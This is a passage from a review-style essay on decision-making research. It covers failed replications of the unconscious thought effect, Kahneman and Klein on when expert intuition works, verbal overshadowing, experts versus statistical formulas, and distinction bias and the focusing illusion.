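The gap between 60 and 25 percent could mean that distraction helped or that thinking did harm. Only a comparison with people who choose immediately can tell which, and the car experiments had no such group. Dijksterhuis (2004), in *Think Different*, included one in earlier experiments on apartments and reported that people chose better after distraction than after thinking or when choosing immediately. But Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, point out that in one of those experiments the advantage over choosing immediately falls short of the usual threshold for significance.

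David Shanks thought the participants told to think chose worse because they had to rely on memory. His letter to *Science* and the reply both appear in Bownds's blog post *Complex Choices Better Made Unconsciously* (2006). Participants could not look at the facts again, so those told to think spent four minutes trying to recall details such as whether the Hatsdun or the Kaiwa had no cupholders, and probably confused themselves. Shanks suggested that the anagram solvers had already settled on a car by the time they had seen all the facts, and stuck to it. Real car buyers can look up what they have forgotten, and he expected almost everyone to choose the best car if they could spend the four minutes studying the facts.

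Dijksterhuis and his co-authors replied that people who deliberated still did badly when all the facts about each car were presented together, and even when they had all the information at hand. They also cited the apartment experiments as evidence that distracted people don't just stick to a first impression, and the results from shoppers as evidence from real decisions. The point about having the information at hand answers Shanks most directly, but it rests on the experiment by Dijksterhuis and van Olden, which measured people's later satisfaction, not whether they could identify the option with the most good features.

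The other problem is that the experimenters decided which car was best by counting each car's good features. Suppose two cars differ as follows, and one driver divides ten points among the features according to how much each matters to her.

| Feature | Car A | Car B | Experimenters' weight | Driver's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | bad | good | 1 | 6 |
| Sunroof | good | good | 1 | 2 |
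| Cupholders | good | bad | 1 | 1 |
| Choice of colours | good | bad | 1 | 1 |
| **Total for A** | | | **3** | **4** |
| **Total for B** | | | **2** | **8** |

The experimenters would call A the best car, although B is worth twice as much to her.

Random assignment should split such drivers about evenly between the groups, so the scoring might just make everyone look less competent. The scoring would favour distraction only if thinking led people to apply their own priorities more strictly, which is quite possible. Newell and Shanks report in the MIT Press Reader that later studies, including one of their own, asked participants how much each attribute mattered to them. Most participants chose the option their own ratings favoured, whether they had thought about it, worked on something else or chosen at once.

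### Larger tests

By 2012, Nieuwenstein and van Rijn had counted 55 published experiments comparing judgments made after thinking with judgments made after distraction. Judgments were better after distraction in 25 of them and better after thinking in four, and the other 26 found no significant difference. In almost every experiment where distraction led to better judgments, the thinkers had done no better than chance. When the thinkers did better than chance, distraction rarely had an advantage. This fits Shanks's idea that the thinkers were hopelessly confused, but luck could also explain it, because an experiment is more likely to find a significant advantage for distraction if its thinkers happen to do badly.

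Dijksterhuis and other defenders of the theory instead attributed the mixed results to differences in how the experiments were run. In a 2011 meta-analysis led by Madelijn Strick, they found a small average advantage for distraction (an effect size of about 0.22). The advantage was larger, for example, when the distraction was a word-search puzzle rather than anagrams, when pictures accompanied the facts, and when the facts about each option were presented together.

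*On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) reports a large experiment that met all these conditions. In it, 399 first-year psychology students in Amsterdam each chose one of four cars and one of four apartments. Each option had 12 features, each shown for 2.5 seconds. Students made one choice after three minutes of word search and the other after thinking, either for three minutes or for as long as they liked.

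The students chose the best option 61.9 percent of the time after the puzzle and 58.2 percent of the time after thinking, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .30). When only first choices are counted, which is closest to the original design, the rates were 55.2 percent after the puzzle and 55.6 percent after thinking. With about 200 students in each group, these rates are compatible with a true gap of up to about ten points in either direction, but not with one near the original 35. Nieuwenstein and colleagues calculated that the result was almost eight times as probable if distraction makes no difference as if it helps as much as six earlier experiments by the theory's supporters suggested.

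Their meta-analysis covered 61 comparisons, all involving choices with at least 30 facts. Forty-five showed no significant difference, 12 favoured distraction and four favoured thinking. The average effect of 0.15 in favour of distraction was small but statistically significant. However, all 12 significant results favouring distraction came from the smaller studies.

That pattern suggests publication bias. If researchers published everything, small studies would miss the true value by a lot, but about equally often in either direction. Here, many small studies found a large advantage for distraction, and few found an equally large one for thinking. Nieuwenstein and colleagues applied a standard correction, which adds mirror images of the unbalanced studies and recalculates the average. This added ten studies and reduced the effect to 0.018 (margin of error −0.10 to 0.14). The correction involves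 guessing at studies that nobody has seen, so I would put little weight on the exact figure, but the large experiment supports the same conclusion without any correction.

Nieuwenstein and colleagues think the two conditions produced similar results because people had already made up their minds while reading. Students who could think for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average, and those who had to think for three minutes did no worse.

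### Doctors' diagnoses

Some scholars had meanwhile begun to recommend unconscious thought to doctors. In a 2010 experiment by de Vries and colleagues, clinical psychology students read two complicated case descriptions and diagnosed them more accurately after four minutes of word puzzles than after four minutes of thinking. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks, 2015) combined this result with three other studies of medical judgments by clinicians or students. The average effect was 0.14 in favour of distraction, with a confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.43, so the data are consistent with a modest benefit, no benefit or slight harm. Unlike the studies of cars and apartments, the medical studies showed no sign of publication bias.

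Distraction seemed to help novices a little (0.24) and hurt experts a little (−0.14). Neither effect differs reliably from zero, but the two differ significantly from each other. Dijksterhuis had earlier suggested the opposite pattern, with experts benefiting most. Deliberating didn't reliably improve diagnoses either. In one of the studies, family doctors who could deliberate for as long as they needed typically took seven seconds.

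The meta-analysis left out patients' own decisions. In *Assessment of Unconscious Decision Aids Applied to Complex Patient-Centered Medical Decisions* (Manigault, Handley and Whillock, 2015), people choosing between treatments picked the best one more often after three minutes of distraction than when they chose immediately, but their ratings of the treatments showed no significant difference.

### Later experiments

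Positive results have continued to appear. In *Not Merely Experiential* (2017), people who had solved anagrams were better at judging potential roommates than people who had thought about them, but no better at choosing one. *Similar Effects for Resting State and Unconscious Thought* (2018) reports that both rest and distraction led to better choices than conscious thought.

*A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect* (Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt, 2021) is the most informative later test. It reports three experiments on choosing apartments, with 822 people in all. The researchers left out rent and size so that no single feature would dominate, and scored people by how much higher they rated the best apartment than the worst. In the first two experiments, people who spent the interval on an easy letter-matching task did better than those told to think, but in the third and largest they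 did not. Across all three, the difference was 0.15 standard deviations, the same as the uncorrected average in the 2015 meta-analysis. An effect of that size would put the average distracted person ahead of about 56 percent of those told to think.

Their second experiment also included 59 people who rated the apartments immediately. The thinkers did not do significantly worse than this group, and the distracted groups did not do significantly better. So even where distraction beat thinking, there was no clear evidence that thinking did harm.

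Dijksterhuis has not given up the theory. In *A Case for Thinking Without Consciousness*, Dijksterhuis and Strick (2016) argue that people make progress on problems that take months or years, such as a scientific discovery, partly while they are consciously thinking about something else. Experiments that allow three minutes for a choice between fictional cars can hardly support or refute this claim, but such experiments were the main reason for believing that the unconscious chooses better.

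The failure of these experiments does not settle whether analyzing reasons does harm, because participants did not have to write down their reasons. They were only told to think silently, and many hardly did. Participants whom Steindorf and colleagues told to think about apartments reported spending about half the time thinking about unrelated things. The options were also lists of features, so stated reasons would miss less about them than about a Monet painting.

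The results don't support careful thought either, because people who spent extra minutes thinking gained no measurable benefit. They had to keep 48 facts in their heads without pen and paper, so Franklin would have expected this result.

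## When trained intuition beats analysis, and when it does not

Nobody in the car experiments had experience with the cars. Some people who have made the same kind of decision for years do well without much analysis. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how commanders of firefighting crews decide what to do when they have no time to list their options. The researchers expected the commanders to compare only two options, but a commander usually thought of just one and needed no others.

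Klein later wrote about this work with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for research on errors in intuitive judgment. Kahneman and Klein (2009) write in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that a commander recognizes a fire as a familiar kind and thinks of an action that suits such fires. The commander then imagines carrying it out in this particular building. If it would work, the crew goes ahead. If not, the commander adjusts the plan, and moves on to the next most plausible action only if no easy adjustment would work. So commanders do deliberate, but they evaluate one plan at a time instead of comparing several to find the best.

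The field studies of fire commanders had no comparison group in which commanders were randomly assigned to list their options first. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking colleagues, who might say that a fire would have spread less if a particular person had been in charge. The studies are good evidence that experienced people can decide well without comparing options, but they don't show that comparing options would make their decisions worse.

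Experience helped political experts much less. Philip Tetlock collected their long-term forecasts and later compared them with what happened. In results published in 2005, highly educated specialists were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. These specialists too had spent years on their subject, so experience alone doesn't make intuition reliable.

### Reliable cues and the chance to learn them

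Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree about expert intuition, but after several years of discussion they agreed on most points. They adopt Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as nothing more than recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. Chess masters, who may know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, recognize a promising move much as a child recognizes a dog.

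If intuition is recognition, people can become skilled at it only under two conditions. The environment must contain reliable cues to what is happening or what will happen next, and people must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. People can learn cues they can't name, and a cue can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. For example, poker players can't know which card will come next, but good bets pay off more often than bad ones, so players can learn to recognize good bets.

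Long-range political forecasting fails because it lacks reliable cues. Kahneman and Klein give the example of the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao. If they had been female, the twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how. Fire commanders have reliable cues and plenty of practice in ordinary buildings, but not in a skyscraper whose supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding.

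In a 1992 review, James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and people who select job applicants. Nurses, physicians and auditors fell into both groups because they do some parts of their work well and others badly. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but emerges only under certain conditions.

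Reliable cues and practice may not be enough, however. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn but overlooked important variables and paid too much attention to a player's appearance. Slow feedback may explain this, since scouts wait years to find out whether a teenager succeeds. But the conditions can predict which experts will fail only if people judge the quality of the feedback before they know how the experts performed.

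The psychologist Robin Hogarth classified learning environments by their feedback, which is accurate and reliable in a kind environment and missing or biased in a wicked one. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) quotes his example of a kind environment, in which a meteorologist knows a lot about weather systems and has plenty of current information. Forecasters also find out the next day whether it rained. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of a wicked one, in which an early twentieth-century physician often had an intuition that certain patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and, because he didn't wash his hands, infected them, so their illness misled him into thinking he could predict the disease.

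Many employers face a milder version of this problem. A manager who hires on gut feeling sees how the people they hire perform, but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Even after meeting hundreds of applicants over twenty years, the manager may not have discovered any mistaken rejections.

### Confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman had learned to distrust confidence as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. After watching candidates in field tests and interviewing them, he felt he knew them and could predict how they would perform. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

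Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well pieces of information fit together rather than on their quality. Weak, redundant evidence therefore makes people too confident. For example, a candidate who is tall, has a loud voice and stands up straight may seem a born leader for three separate reasons, though none of these traits has much to do with commanding a platoon.

A wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. The answer is 5 cents. People could catch the mistake by adding up the prices, but about half of students at universities such as MIT and Harvard get it wrong, as do up to 90 percent at some less selective ones.

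Weather forecasters and engineers typically refuse to judge matters outside their field. Kahneman and Klein think they learned this from clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Confidence may therefore be a better sign of accuracy in people who have had good feedback, but people who don't know whether their feedback has been good can't tell from how confident they feel.

### Stating reasons when there is a right answer

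If skilled intuition is recognition, having to give reasons might interfere with it. Halberstadt and Levine (1999) asked self-described basketball experts to predict the eight games in one round of the American college championship, in 1995 and again in 1996. One group analyzed their reasons and listed three for each game. The other group went by gut feeling and avoided long analysis.

*Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter in a guide to predicting the championship, reports that people who gave reasons picked 65.2 percent of the winners, while those who did not picked 70.4 percent. The difference was statistically significant but small, less than half a game in a round of eight. The betting favourites won 78.1 percent of the time, so picking them would have been more accurate than either group's predictions.

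There were also only 16 games. If 75 percent of the people who gave reasons picked the loser of one game, and only 35 percent of the others did, that game would account for 2.5 points of the 5.2-point gap. If the other team had won, the gap would have been only 0.2 points. Statistical significance is evidence that other fans would have done much the same with these games, but it is weaker evidence of how they would do with other games.

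Halberstadt and Levine offered two explanations. Thinking of reasons may bring specific facts to mind, such as a player's recent form, which people then weigh more heavily than how well each team has generally done. Or predicting may be an automatic skill, like riding a bicycle, that people disrupt by thinking about it. The chapter also describes research by Tina Kiesler and colleagues that supports the first explanation. People who did best on a 25-question basketball test were the worst at picking winners, and the reasons they gave suggested they relied too much on what they knew about particular teams and too little on past results.

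Knowledge seems to have protected women in the poster study from the effects of analyzing reasons, though the evidence was weak. The basketball fans, however, did worse after analyzing reasons even though they considered themselves experts. The difference may depend on whether people have learned to put their knowledge into words. An art course teaches people to discuss paintings, but people can watch basketball for years without explaining why a team will win. Halberstadt and Wilson cite a study by Melcher and Schooler (1996) in which describing a wine's taste could harm memory for it, and perceptual and verbal expertise had different effects on that harm.

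The best evidence that words can interfere with other kinds of knowledge comes from memory for faces. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some participants then spent five minutes describing the robber in writing, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described the robber were later 25 percentage points less likely to identify him from eight photographs. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

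Later studies found smaller effects, and a 2012 analysis suggested publication bias. In *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014), 31 laboratories preregistered their plans and repeated the experiment with the original video and photographs. Partway through, one laboratory noticed that the instructions had the tasks in the wrong order. Participants described the robber right after the video, then did a crossword for 20 minutes before the lineup. In the experiment the organizers meant to copy, the 20 minutes came before the description. Before anyone had analyzed the results, the organizers arranged a second round in the intended order, and 22 of the laboratories took part.

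| Order of tasks after the video | Original effect, in percentage points | Effect in the replication | 95% confidence interval | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, description, lineup | −25 | −16.3 | −20.5 to −12.1 | 22 |
| Description, wait, lineup | −22 | −4.0 | −7.2 to −0.9 | 31 |

When the wait came before the description, people who described the robber did worse in all 22 laboratories. When the description came before the wait, no single laboratory's result ruled out an effect of zero, but the combined results showed a small one. Publication bias can't explain either result, since the report includes every participating laboratory. Verbal overshadowing therefore has much firmer support than the jam study or the idea that distraction improves complex choices, which failed its largest test.

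How describing the robber affects people is less clear. Schooler (2014) points out that in the replications, it made people more likely to say that the robber wasn't in the lineup, but not more likely to pick an innocent man. Describing him may have made people more cautious without damaging their memory, and caution could only hurt their scores because the robber was always there. Police lineups don't always include the culprit, and when they don't, a cautious witness is less likely to accuse an innocent person.

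The effect extends beyond one video. In *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, which used different materials, both age groups made fewer correct identifications after giving a description. But timing matters a great deal. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* (Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which describing a face improved recognition, most often when people described it immediately after seeing it and were tested later.

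People normally recognize a face as a whole. Schooler suggests that writing a description gets them thinking about separate features, such as the nose and chin, and that they may still be doing so when they see the lineup. This would explain why the harm is greatest when the lineup immediately follows the description. It would also explain why, as *Let's talk about faces* mentions, the effect is larger in people with more perceptual expertise in faces, who presumably have more skill to disrupt.

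### Matching the way of thinking to the task

Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist who studied judgment, expected people to be most accurate when their way of thinking suited the task, so he thought it was a mistake to ask whether intuition or analysis is better in general. He placed ways of thinking on a continuum from intuitive to analytical and called the mixtures in between quasi-rational. He placed tasks on a similar continuum, according to the kind of thinking they encourage. For example, judging a road from a film of it, with dozens of cues in view at once, encourages intuition, while working from a few measurements and a formula encourages analysis.

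Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1984) had expert highway engineers do three tasks with the information displayed in three different ways. They compared the engineers' intuitive judgments with the engineers' own analytical ones, and measured both against the facts. Earlier studies had often compared people's intuitions with answers that the researchers had worked out analytically, so intuition could match analysis but never beat it.

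Engineers were often more accurate when they used intuitive or quasi-rational thinking than when they used analysis. Analysis occasionally produced very large errors, as a slip in a formula can, but these didn't fully explain its poorer results. Accuracy also depended partly on how well an engineer's way of thinking matched the task, as Hammond had predicted.

McMackin and Slovic (2000) ran an experiment more like the jam study, reported in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* They had people reason explicitly about an intuitive task and an analytic one, both with objective measures of accuracy. Reasoning made people's judgments worse on the intuitive task and better on the analytic one. This could explain why writing down reasons might lead people to choose a worse jam but a better mortgage. However, the idea is useful only if people can tell beforehand which kind of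 task they face, and many decisions involve both kinds. Choosing a house, for example, involves comparing prices and floor areas but also judging how each house feels.

A later study casts doubt on how general the pattern is. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), 144 people estimated how poisonous imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. The features combined in a complicated way, so people did better if they remembered similar bugs than if they tried to work out a rule. They learned the correct answer in each of 250 practice trials, and after 20 of these trials, one group had to justify their estimate well enough for someone else to reproduce it.

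Justification didn't hurt people here, as it should have if it pushes them towards rules. In the final test, on a scale from 0 to 50, the group that gave justifications was off by 6.2 points on average and a control group by 5.5. The researchers calculated that results like these were between five and six times as probable if justification made no difference as if it did. In a second experiment, where the features simply added up, justification didn't help. Its only effect was to make people less confident on the trials where they had to justify their answers.

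The two sets of results don't flatly contradict each other. McMackin and Slovic were interested in reasons people consider before deciding, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' participants gave theirs afterwards, and only occasionally. The bug task also provided unusually helpful feedback. If a justification misled people, the next correct answer would help to correct them, whereas people choosing posters get no such correction. The bug study also gives Hammond's idea some support, since people who relied on remembered bugs were more accurate than people who relied on a rule, whether or not they had to justify their answers.

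### Experts against simple formulas

The most extensive evidence on expert judgment comes from comparisons with statistical formulas, and the experts are rarely more accurate. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinical psychologists and others predicted outcomes such as academic success or violence. Simple formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only some of the information the experts had. Grove and colleagues (2000) later reviewed 136 such comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formula was more accurate in 63, the experts were more accurate in eight, and there was no real difference in 65, so the formula did at least as well in 94 percent.

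In an experiment published in 1970, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He already knew the diagnoses of all 861 patients. For each clinician, he calculated a formula that weighted the test's 11 scales to match that clinician's judgments as closely as possible. He then compared the formulas' predictions with the clinicians' judgments on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians whose judgments they were based on.

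A formula that copies a clinician uses no information the clinician lacks, but it can be more accurate because it applies the clinician's weights the same way every time. Suppose that a clinician's usual weights produce scores that correlate .50 with the true diagnoses. The clinician departs from those weights at random, so the actual judgments correlate only .80 with the scores. The clinician's accuracy is then .50 × .80, or .40, while the formula's is .50. A 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth confirmed that consistency accounts for much of the advantage of formulas over people.

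Kahneman and Klein don't conclude that experts are incompetent. Most of the studies comparing experts with formulas involved noisy, complicated situations with only weak cues. Formulas are better than people at finding such cues and using them consistently. None of the studies showed clinicians missing a strong cue that the formula had found. Formulas also do better on very predictable tasks, where a person's attention may lapse. Loan defaults are hard to predict because they are so rare. Kahneman and Klein therefore think that formulas should replace loan officers' judgment, as they largely have, making decisions fairer and faster.

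This is strong evidence against relying on an expert's intuition where a good formula exists, but it does not show that experts should deliberate more. The clinicians were presumably free to deliberate, and they were still less accurate than the formulas. Analyzing reasons may even make their judgments worse, since Levine and colleagues found that it makes people weight features less consistently. A formula applies the same weights to everyone, and those weights come from a single analysis of many past cases.

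Few personal choices allow for such a formula. Kahneman and Klein note that it requires a measurable outcome, a list of the relevant variables, many similar cases and conditions that won't soon change. A bank has records of thousands of old loans and whether borrowers repaid them, but someone considering becoming a teacher has no comparable records of people with the same tastes.

### Two decisions

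A nurse in intensive care for newborns may feel that a baby is developing an infection and have to decide whether to call a doctor before the blood test comes back. Reliable cues exist, because an infection affects a baby before the symptoms are obvious. An experienced nurse has also had the chance to learn them by caring for many sick infants and soon finding out which ones were infected. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which experienced nurses detected such infections before the tests were positive, though at first they couldn't explain how.

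The hospital should therefore let the nurse act on intuition without first demanding a convincing explanation. Reasons can still be useful later. By asking the nurses about specific incidents instead of their general method, the researchers identified a range of cues, some of them missing from the medical literature, and turned them into a training program for new nurses. A few of these cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who had just arrived from an adult ward might feel equally sure and be wrong, and should get a second opinion.

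A financial analyst who has followed a company for ten years may have a strong feeling that its shares are about to rise. The analyst may be a good judge of whether the company's products will sell, but predicting a rise means judging whether the shares are worth more than they cost. Other investors can see the same public information and have already bought or sold because of it, so if there were a reliable public sign that the price would rise, it would have risen already.

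Even with ten years of practice, the analyst can't learn cues that don't exist. The feedback may even do harm, because some analysts will have a lucky run and mistake it for skill. Knowing so much about the company also helps the analyst build a consistent story, which adds confidence without improving the forecast. The analyst should ignore the feeling, but listing reasons to buy wouldn't help either, since the price already reflects any public fact on the list.

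## Comparing options side by side and predicting what they will be like

Fire commanders usually judge one plan at a time, but someone choosing a house or a job more often compares several options. Psychologists call comparing options joint evaluation and judging one on its own separate evaluation. People who see two options together often prefer one of them, while people who see only one at a time put a higher value on the other. Janis and Mann recommended comparing options, but most of us end up living with a single house and a single job, so a preference that depends on comparison may not last after the choice.

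### Two dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were music majors planning to spend between $10 and $50 on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both descriptions and others saw only one, and all said how much they would pay.

| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
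|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both | $19 | $27 |
| Students who saw only one | $24 | $20 |

The study shows that the larger dictionary loses its lead when people see it alone, since the change in valuations between seeing both dictionaries and seeing only one is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). It is weaker evidence that people who see only one dictionary value the larger one less than the smaller one, because the $4 gap between those two groups of students could be due to chance (p = .10).

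Hsee argues that a student who sees only one dictionary can't tell whether 20,000 entries is a lot, but knows that a torn cover is a flaw. He calls this difference evaluability. A number affects a judgment only if people can tell whether it is good, which takes more than knowing what the number means. A traveller in an unfamiliar country knows what $50 is, but may not know whether it is a good price for a hotel room.

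*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports a test of the idea in which 294 students each rated the potential of one foreign applicant, who had taken an invented exam, to succeed at university. Some students knew nothing about how people usually scored on the exam, some knew the average was 1,250, and some knew scores ranged from 1,100 to 1,400.

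| What students knew | Rating (0–10) for a score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other scores | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The lowest and highest scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students given no background on the scores rated the applicant only 0.7 points higher with the best possible score than with the worst. Students who knew the average mostly distinguished scores above it from scores below it. Among those who knew the full range, the difference between the best and worst scores was 5.3 points.

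If missing knowledge causes the reversal, supplying it should remove the reversal. Hsee had 202 students price one or both of two CD players, one with less distortion and the other with room for more discs. Students who saw both offered more for the one with better sound ($228, against $204), while students who saw only one offered more for the one that held more discs ($256, against $212). Hsee then told another group, in one sentence, the range of distortion ratings on the market. They offered more for the better-sounding player whether they saw both ($222, against $186) or only one ($222, against $177).

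When people evaluate options separately, they can even value less over more. Hsee (1998) described a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces to some people. Others read about a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones, and nine broken ones that a buyer could throw away. People who saw only one set offered more for the smaller set, while people who saw both offered more for the larger. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) mentions a similar case from a collection by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which ten valuable baseball cards tend to seem worth more on their own than with three lesser cards added.

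Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated Hsee's 1998 experiments and call the replication mostly successful. The abstract of a conference talk about it, SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), reports that 403 people took part. The preference for less in separate evaluations appeared in all three studies, with effect sizes of 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76, compared with Hsee's 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97. Support was weaker for the unsurprising claim that people who see both options prefer the one with more.

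### Choosing between two, living with one

In all these experiments, comparing options seems to improve judgment, or at least to inform it. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that it can also lead people to choose things they will enjoy less. People usually compare options when they choose but then live with only one, so they give too much weight to differences they will not notice later. Hsee and Zhang describe a man choosing between two equally expensive pairs of loudspeakers. In the shop he could hear that the ugly pair sounded slightly better, so he bought it. At home he had nothing to compare the sound with, but he saw how ugly the speakers were every day, and he soon moved them to the basement.

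They expect comparing to exaggerate differences of degree, such as between a 3,000- and a 4,000-square-foot house, but not the difference between something good and something bad, such as walking to work and driving for an hour. This is because a person who considers a single value can usually tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good or how bad. The line between good and bad may lie at zero, at an average the person knows or at what the person is used to.

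In their first study, 249 students imagined that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. One group compared four possible sales figures and predicted, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy they would be with each. The other students each considered only one figure.

| Copies sold | Happiness, comparing all four | Happiness, considering one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
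| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the sales figures expected to be 5.2 points happier with 240 buyers than with 80. Among students who considered only one figure, the difference was 0.7. But comparing made the difference between no buyers and 80 look smaller. When Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with a professor's grade for the book, comparing grades and considering only one gave almost identical results, because students already know how good a B is.

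The study shows that comparing options changes predictions, but not which predictions are right, because all of these students were imagining their feelings. In a second study, with 360 students, some did a task and others only predicted how it would make them feel. The task was to read 10 or 25 words that were either pleasant, such as "love", or unpleasant, such as "hatred". Students who compared the tasks expected 25 pleasant words to make them happier than 10 (6.73 and 6.03), and 25 unpleasant words to make them unhappier than 10 (3.33 and 4.00). Among students who read the words, the number of words made no significant difference to happiness (6.27 and 6.69 for pleasant words, 4.64 and 4.62 for unpleasant ones).

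The best evidence that comparing leads to worse choices comes from an experiment with 243 students in China. Some chose between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Of those choosing for themselves, 65 percent chose the failure and the large chocolate, and those choosing for someone else did the same. Other students were given one combination without knowing about the other. On a scale from −4 to 4, those who wrote about a success averaged 2.41 and those who wrote about a failure −0.71. The small chocolate pleased people about as much as the large one (1.94 and 1.65).

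Most people seem to have predicted wrongly, rather than chosen the large chocolate knowing that it would make for a worse few minutes. When Hsee and Zhang asked 33 more students which combination would make other people happier, 66 percent named the failure and the large chocolate.

Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated the first two studies with 824 people. The poem-book result replicated but the word result did not, though their participants copied and pasted the words, which may feel different from reading them. This is awkward for the theory, because in the study that replicated, everyone imagined the outcome rather than experiencing it. The replication did not include the chocolate experiment. Hsee and Zhang had found the same pattern with pleasant and unpleasant pictures accompanied by louder or softer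 noise, but that was also their own work. It is well established that comparing options changes what people predict, but less certain that it makes them choose things they enjoy less.

Ratings from different people are also hard to compare. A poet with 80 buyers and a poet with 240 may both circle 7 because they have different ideas of good sales. If they swapped places, they might notice a difference that their ratings didn't reflect.

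### Two job offers

Hsee and Zhang's main example is a woman choosing between an interesting job that pays $60,000 a year and a tedious one that pays $70,000. Invented scores show how she could try to pick the job that would make her happiest and still pick the wrong one.

| | Interesting job, $60,000 | Tedious job, $70,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Salary, while comparing | 4 | 8 |
| Work, while comparing | 7 | 4 |
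| **Total while comparing** | **11** | **12** |
| Salary, once in the job | 6 | 6.5 |
| Work, once in the job | 7 | 4 |
| **Total once in the job** | **13** | **10.5** |

She takes the tedious job because it scores one point higher when she compares the two, and she ends up 2.5 points worse off than she could have been. The salaries are four points apart in the comparison but only half a point apart in daily life, while the scores for the work stay the same because tedium is bad with or without a comparison. In the example of the Monet and the cat poster, analyzing reasons changed how much each feature counted. Here every feature counts the same throughout, but comparing exaggerates the difference between the salaries. The two errors can therefore occur separately. In the poster experiment, the women in the control group also saw all five posters together, and most of them chose well.

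The tedious job in this example can still be the better choice. If she needs $65,000 to cover her rent and debts, only the tedious job pays enough, and she will notice the difference every month. If the lower salary then scores 2 and the higher one 7 once she is in the job, the tedious job wins by 11 to 9. She may also want the money for something other than her own enjoyment, such as a child's education. Hsee and colleagues apply their argument mainly to decisions whose purpose is a good experience.

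A different mistake could lead her to the same job. Hsee and Zhang describe research in which most people said they would choose a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach over a small one shaped like a heart, although most expected to enjoy the heart more. They predicted their enjoyment well enough but didn't act on it, apparently because size seemed a more rational basis for choosing than shape. This is closer to what happened with the posters, where women moved towards the option that was easier to defend in writing.

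### Would you be happier in California?

People can exaggerate the difference between two options even when they judge only one of them. Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, surveyed large samples of students in Southern California and the Midwest. Some rated their own satisfaction with life, and others predicted the ratings of a student like themselves in one of the two regions. Students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their lives overall, but students in both predicted that Californians would be more satisfied.

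The weather explained much of the mistake. Californians did like their climate better, but it had little to do with how satisfied they were with life as a whole. Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion, in which whatever people are thinking about seems more important than it will be when they are not thinking about it. A Midwesterner imagining California thinks about sunshine because it differs from home, while a student who lives there thinks about exams, friends and money, much as a student in Ohio does.

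The focusing illusion and distinction bias both make people overrate whatever distinguishes the options, but for different reasons. In distinction bias, people misjudge how much difference an extra amount of something will make, while in the focusing illusion they overlook the parts of their lives that the choice won't change. The woman with two job offers could make both mistakes, by overrating the extra $10,000 and by forgetting that she would have the same friends and bad knee at either job.

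The California study didn't follow anyone who moved, so it can't rule out that a particular Midwesterner would be happier there. Californians may also have got used to the sun and started to judge their lives by a higher standard. Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) avoided some of these problems by studying students whose university assigned their housing by lottery. The students overestimated how much happier they would be in a desirable dormitory than in an undesirable one. Their predictions gave a lot of weight to the buildings, which differed greatly, and little to social life, which would be similar in any dormitory.

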